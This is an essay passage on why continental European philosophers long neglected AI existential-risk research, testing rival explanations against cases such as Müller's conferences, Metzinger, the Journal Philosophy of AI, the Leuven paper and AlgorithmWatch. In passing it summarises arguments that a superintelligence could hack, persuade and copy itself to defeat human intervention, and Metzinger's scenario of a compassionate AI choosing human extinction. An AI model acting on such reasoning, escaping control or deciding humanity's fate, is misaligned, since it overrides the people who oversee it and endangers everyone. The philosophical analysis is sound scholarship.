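If the analytic–continental divide were the main cause of AI risk thought's isolation, we would expect analytic philosophers in Germany or Belgium to have joined the field early, since nothing in their training stood in the way. We would also expect English-speaking fields outside continental philosophy to be well connected to AI safety, and British and American departments that specialise in continental philosophy to be as cut off from it as those in Paris or Frankfurt.

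| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic–continental split | Analytic philosophers in continental Europe join early | Partly true: a few did, through British or effective altruist contacts |
| | English-speaking fields outside continental philosophy are well connected to AI safety | False |
| | Continental departments in Britain and America are as cut off as those in Paris or Frankfurt | Nobody has counted |
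| Language | The neglect ends where readers have the books in their own language | False for most of the important books |
| Publication speed | Slower fields catch up after a few years | False |
| Money and geography | Only people near the donors and institutes take part | Partly true |
| Suspicion of Silicon Valley | Critics of the industry keep their distance, whatever their tradition | True, but they attack AI risk thought and do not ignore it |
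| Disbelief in the capabilities | Interest grows as AI improves | True, but other things changed at the same time |

### Early entrants on the continent

Vincent Müller, a German philosopher who taught in Thessaloniki, held a conference there on the philosophy of AI in 2011. The Society for the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence's *6th Conference on “Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence”* lists later meetings in Oxford, Leeds, Gothenburg, Erlangen and Amsterdam. In December 2012 Müller and Bostrom organised another conference, in Oxford, on the risks of human-level AI. In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, his introduction to its papers, Müller (2014) worried that such work could look "more like theological speculation than like science or analytic philosophy". He cited Dreyfus among the critics who had given reasons to think that AI would not become a full agent, and he doubted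 that anything could have goals without being able to feel pleasure and pain. A phenomenologist could have written much of this, but Müller took it as a reason for caution and continued the research.

In 2015 Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher of mind at Mainz, wrote a German discussion paper with five others for a foundation that promotes effective altruism. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Mannino, Althaus et al. 2015) presented Bostrom's main ideas, including the orthogonality thesis, and compared humanity's future position to that of chimpanzees today. Eight professors endorsed its main points, most of them in AI or computing and none in philosophy. The number of philosophers the foundation asked is unknown, but the list of endorsers suggests that German computer scientists were easier to recruit than German philosophers of any tradition.

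In the newspaper essay *Die mitfühlende Superintelligenz, die Böses schafft*, Metzinger (2017) imagined a superintelligence that understands altruism better than people do and concludes that human life contains more suffering than joy. Such a machine might decide that the kindest outcome would be for humanity to die out. This danger differs from that of Omohundro's chess robot because the machine would do harm out of compassion.

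In Munich, philosophers who use logic and probability theory came to AI risk by a more academic route. *Editorial to “Decision theory and the future of AI”* (Liu, Hartmann and Price, 2021) describes conferences that the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy ran with two Cambridge centres, one of them devoted to existential risk, in Cambridge in 2017, Munich in 2018 and Canberra in 2019. The Munich center's *Workshop on Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) aimed to apply decision theory to the beneficial development of AI. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the speakers in Munich came from Konstanz, Innsbruck, Zurich and Berlin as well as from Google DeepMind. They could take part without agreeing about extinction because decision theory was already their subject.

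These cases support the analytic–continental split over geography as an explanation, because Munich is no closer to Oxford than Frankfurt is. But there are few of them, and they came at least six years after Bostrom's institute opened. Most analytic philosophers in continental Europe, like most in Britain and America, ignored AI risk until about 2023.

### A journal in Cologne

The journal *Philosophy of AI* grew out of Müller's conferences. He and Guido Löhr, who works in Amsterdam, edit it, and they founded it in Erlangen in December 2023 together with the society that runs the conferences. Its *About the Journal* page invites work "with an analytic orientation, broadly construed", and gives the lack of an analytic journal for the philosophy of AI as a reason for founding it. The editorial team has some of that breadth, since one of the editors, Lucy Osler, works on phenomenology.

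Löhr (2025), in *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of “Philosophy of AI”*, explains that AI has brought new professorships, research groups and degree programmes to philosophy and that the field needed its own journal. This German-run analytic journal gave its most prominent place, the opening of its first volume, to an article by Cappelen and colleagues on how humanity might escape extinction by AI. Four replies follow, with a response from Cappelen and colleagues.

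In another article in the volume, Andrea Sauchelli of Lingnan University in Hong Kong examines the assumptions about ourselves behind talk of existential risk. If future AI systems could count as part of "us", or as our legitimate successors, the usual definitions of an existential catastrophe would need revision. This is close to Hecker's question of what the researchers are trying to save, but Sauchelli reaches it through analytic work on personal identity. An analytic philosopher can therefore raise Hecker's problem without reading Heidegger.

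Cologne's university library also hosts a second new journal, *Philosophy & Digitality*. It too is free to read and publishes in English, but its contributors include media theorists such as Sybille Krämer, Elena Esposito and M. Beatrice Fazi. Its first special issue, published in July 2025, was on language models and the patterns of human language use. *Philosophy of AI* also ran papers on language models that year, in which Steffen Koch and Mitchell Green disagreed about whether a model's words can refer to things. The two journals share a subject, a language and a host, but only *Philosophy of AI* began with the topic of human extinction.

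The split predicts this pattern, because the factors the rival explanations rely on are nearly the same for both journals. Still, this compares only one volume with one special issue, and nobody would expect an issue about language to discuss extinction.

### The Leuven paper

The examination of arguments against AI existential risk by Swoboda and colleagues comes mainly from the Institute of Philosophy at KU Leuven in Belgium, where four of the seven authors work. Others have posts in Poznań and Utrecht, and Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. They took three objections that circulate in newspapers and blogs, restated each as numbered premises and then tested the premises. In the case of what they call the Argument from Human Frailty, the reasoning is roughly this:

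1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only where people are careless, greedy, short-sighted or malicious.
2. Reducing these failings will therefore reduce the risk.
3. We have other good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on studying takeovers by superintelligent machines.

Swoboda and colleagues answer with a dilemma about the first premise. Several research teams might each make a discovery that is harmless alone but dangerous in combination with the others. If this does not count as a human failing, the premise is false. If it does, then every accident with any technology comes from human failings, and the premise is too broad to guide action. People might also have to study takeovers to find out which failings matter most, even though the argument concludes that they can largely neglect takeovers.

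Swoboda and colleagues use the name Checkpoints for Intervention for Richards and colleagues' argument that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. They think the chances after a superintelligence exists are nearly useless, because it could hack, persuade, earn money and copy itself. This reply relies heavily on their definition of a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds people in almost everything, including persuasion. Someone who expects AI to become strong in some areas and stay weak in others can still hope to intervene late. Swoboda and colleagues' doubts about stopping earlier are better founded, since people would have to recognise the danger in advance and competing companies would have to cooperate, and no leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in 2023.

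They also find little evidence that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They conclude that none of the three arguments is a compelling reason to neglect existential risk.

Their method is thoroughly analytic. They say they care less about "exegetic accuracy" than about giving each argument a clear form, and they do not ask whether any critic accepts every premise. Someone trained in hermeneutics would start with what the critics wrote.

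The Leuven institute also houses Husserl's papers. Yet Swoboda and colleagues cite no phenomenologists, nor do they cite Anders or Jonas, who had argued about the end of humanity decades earlier. If institutional separation were the whole cause of the isolation, sharing an institute with phenomenologists should have had some effect. But the institute is large, and most Husserl scholars have no special interest in machines.

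### Neighbours who write in English

The prediction about English-speaking fields fails most clearly. AI safety specialists seldom write papers with AI ethics specialists, language-processing researchers complain that safety researchers ignore their work, and LessWrong's founders were as dismissive of Oxford philosophers as of Parisian ones. The analytic–continental divide does not separate safety researchers from AI ethicists, language-processing researchers or Oxford philosophers. AI safety researchers therefore neglect outsiders in general, and the divide can at most explain why they neglect continental philosophers even more.

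It is uncertain how much the analytic–continental split explains, because no one has compared continental departments in Britain and America with those in France and Germany. Individual cases suggest that English-speaking readers of continental philosophy knew more about AI risk thought than readers in France and Germany. Land argued with Bostrom in detail, Hecker wrote a Cambridge thesis on existential risk, and Schuster and Woods wrote *Calamity Theory* for an English-speaking public. That would count against the split as an explanation, since it predicts no difference between the countries. But none of these writers belonged to a philosophy department specialising in continental thought when they wrote, so their cases are weak evidence about the departments.

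### Language and speed

Most of the books that English-speaking philosophers ignored were available in English, so a lack of translations doesn't explain the neglect. Marcuse wrote *One-Dimensional Man*, which attacks RAND, in English. Arendt published *The Human Condition* in English in 1958, and Heidegger's lecture on technology and Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility* were both available in English before Bostrom went to university. The language explanation works best for Anders, whose main work had no complete English edition for more than sixty years.

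The barrier was even lower in the other direction. Suhrkamp, the publisher of Adorno and Habermas, released *Superintelligenz*, the German translation of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in 2014, the same year as the original. A French edition followed in 2017. Its publisher, Dunod, says the book has been translated into nineteen languages and quotes praise from *Le Monde*.

French philosophers had begun to discuss transhumanism, the movement in which Bostrom and Yudkowsky met, before the translation appeared. In 2018, a reviewer in La Vie des idées, a French online magazine, complained that few had analysed the movement philosophically, and that those who had were very critical. Jean-Michel Besnier, for example, saw it as a return of Gnostic dualism, the ancient belief that the spirit should escape the body. The Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois took transhumanism more seriously. Catherine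 Malabou, a former student of Derrida, published a book on intelligence and AI in 2017. According to La Vie des idées, she thought it was fruitless to oppose the human to the "singularity", the moment when machines overtake people.

These writers knew about the ideas and wrote at about the same time as Metzinger. They wanted to know what the hope or fear of superior machines reveals about how people understand themselves, and did not try to estimate whether such machines would kill anyone. Differences in style explain this better than differences in language.

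Language affects which philosophers from continental Europe get heard, even when they are analytic. Metzinger's German discussion paper had little chance of reaching English-speaking colleagues, who rarely cite work in other languages. The work that did enter the international debate, by Müller, the Munich philosophers and the Leuven group, was written in English.

Publication speed is easier to rule out as the main cause. The Leuven paper by Swoboda and colleagues circulated in January 2025 and appeared in an issue of *Ethics and Information Technology* dated March 2026. *Philosophy of AI* promises quicker decisions and published the replies to Cappelen and colleagues within six months of the article. Publication delays matter in AI research, where a year-old result may be out of date, but they can't explain why someone who published a book on technology in 2024 would overlook *Superintelligence*,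 which had come out ten years earlier, or why Bostrom overlooked books from the 1950s.

### Money and suspicion

The German discussion paper shows that donors linked to effective altruism helped to bring AI risk to continental Europe, but other funders also supported research on it. Liu and colleagues thank the Leverhulme Trust, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and a partnership between the universities of Cambridge and Munich. *Philosophy of AI* receives indirect support from German public research funding and the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation. So analytic philosophers could work on the subject without money from effective altruists, at least after 2017. Nobody has shown that continental philosophers applied for such funds and failed to get them.

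AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates how companies and governments use algorithms, objects to AI risk thought mainly on political grounds. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously and accept that future people matter. They object to making superintelligence the centre of the debate when powerful models already need regulating.

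Critics who allege technological determinism say people talk as if superintelligence were coming whatever anyone does, so the public debates how to align it instead of asking which AI systems it wants and who should build them. The charge fits Sam Altman of OpenAI, whom the critics quote as confident that he knows how to build artificial general intelligence. It does not fit Yudkowsky, whom they list as a pessimistic determinist. They also cite his demand to shut AI development down, which would make no sense if he thought the outcome was inevitable.

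Their charge of false precision largely repeats the case against p(doom), but they also question which risks get numbers. Human rights violations could weaken democracies, weakened democracies could fail to cooperate, and a divided world could then be unable to deal with an existential threat. They think this path to collapse is about as plausible as misaligned AI but gets much less attention from forecasters, perhaps because it has more steps and is harder to model. They admit that showing such a bias would take further research.

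The third charge is that calculation only looks neutral. A sum that puts extinction first seems impartial because almost everyone agrees that extinction is bad, but it leaves out the view that rights are not quantities. Loi and colleagues refer to Kant and to Robert Nozick, who treated rights as limits on how anyone may pursue a goal, not as goods to add up. On this view, a government may not violate the rights of people alive today even to make 10¹⁶ future lives slightly more likely. This is a good objection to Bostrom's calculation, but it does not show that preventing extinction is less urgent than AlgorithmWatch's own work, because most ways of preventing extinction violate nobody's rights.

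Much of this could have come from Habermas, but Loi and colleagues cite an American analytic philosopher instead. The analytic–continental split therefore explains little of their disagreement with AI risk thought, even though they work in Germany, where critical theory began.

Critics reject AI risk thought because they distrust the people who benefit from it. They argue that fear of extinction suits AI companies because it threatens no profits: if AI stays under control, business continues, and if it does not, profits no longer matter. But they overlook the laws that such fear could produce. A pause or a strict licensing system would cost the companies a great deal long before any catastrophe. The critics' evidence of political influence is more concrete. In 2022 a fellowship from Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of the American senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one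 of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the funder had access, but not what advice Katz gave.

Suspicion of this kind appears in every tradition. Gebru shares it, and Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 post by the analytic philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that companies use talk of existential risk to look responsible. Such suspicion also leads people to write about AI risk, often with many references, so it cannot explain silence on the subject. It also came late, since hardly anyone in 2005 could have suspected Bostrom's small institute of serving an AI industry that barely existed.

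### Disbelief in the machines

In 2017 the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who chaired the ethics committee of France's national research centre, published *Le mythe de la Singularité* (The Myth of the Singularity), a book against the fear that AI will escape human control. Continental philosophy alone cannot explain his disbelief, since many American computer scientists shared it at the time.

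An older poll can help show whether philosophers were unusually sceptical. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports a survey of four groups, conducted in 2012 and 2013, that asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, the median year by which respondents thought this had a 50% chance of happening was 2048 for people who had attended the philosophy of AI conference in Thessaloniki, 2050 for members of the Greek AI association and 2040 for the most cited AI researchers. The conference attendees' median was thus only eight years later than that of the leading researchers. However, fewer than half of the attendees replied, and the poll did not cover philosophers who stayed away from such conferences, who were likely to be the most sceptical.

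The progress that overtook some of Dreyfus's predictions has also weakened this reason for neglecting AI risk. Someone who ignored AI risk in 2017 because machines could do only narrow tasks no longer has that reason. Interest grew over these years. The Cologne journal, the Leuven paper, AlgorithmWatch's statement and the Karlsruhe review of 81 papers all date from 2023 or later. AlgorithmWatch's argument starts from how capable machines already are, so it does not depend on their being weak.

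More capable AI will not persuade every continental critic, though. In the 2025 essay *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, Azaïs argues that the real danger is that AI reduces human thought to calculation and people come to behave like machines, not that robots will rise up against humanity. The argument resembles Heidegger's worry that people will see themselves as stock, and it gets stronger as AI improves, because people will hand over more of their thinking to it. A critic who holds this view can accept every forecast of AI capabilities and still think that AI risk researchers are studying the wrong danger.

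### Causes that move together

The split can be distinguished from language and publication speed as an explanation, because some of the ignored books are in English and some are decades old. It can also be distinguished from suspicion of Silicon Valley, which analytic and continental writers share.

The growth of interest after 2022 is harder to explain because AI became more capable and better known, and universities created posts for people who study it, all within about three years. Any of these changes could have attracted the philosophers who write for *Philosophy of AI*. The best evidence that disbelief fell would be changes of mind among people who gained nothing from the new posts, such as retired philosophers who had dismissed the subject in print.

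Tradition is also hard to separate from personal contact. Müller held a post at Bostrom's institute, Metzinger wrote with effective altruists, the Munich centre had partners in Cambridge, and Uuk works for an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. They probably had these contacts partly because analytic philosophers across Europe attend the same conferences and publish in the same English-language journals. A continental philosopher with equally close contacts would help to show whether tradition matters on its own. Dreyfus, who argued with AI researchers for decades, comes nearest. He dismissed the danger because he thought such machines were impossible, so we cannot use his case to separate the effect of tradition from the effect of that belief.
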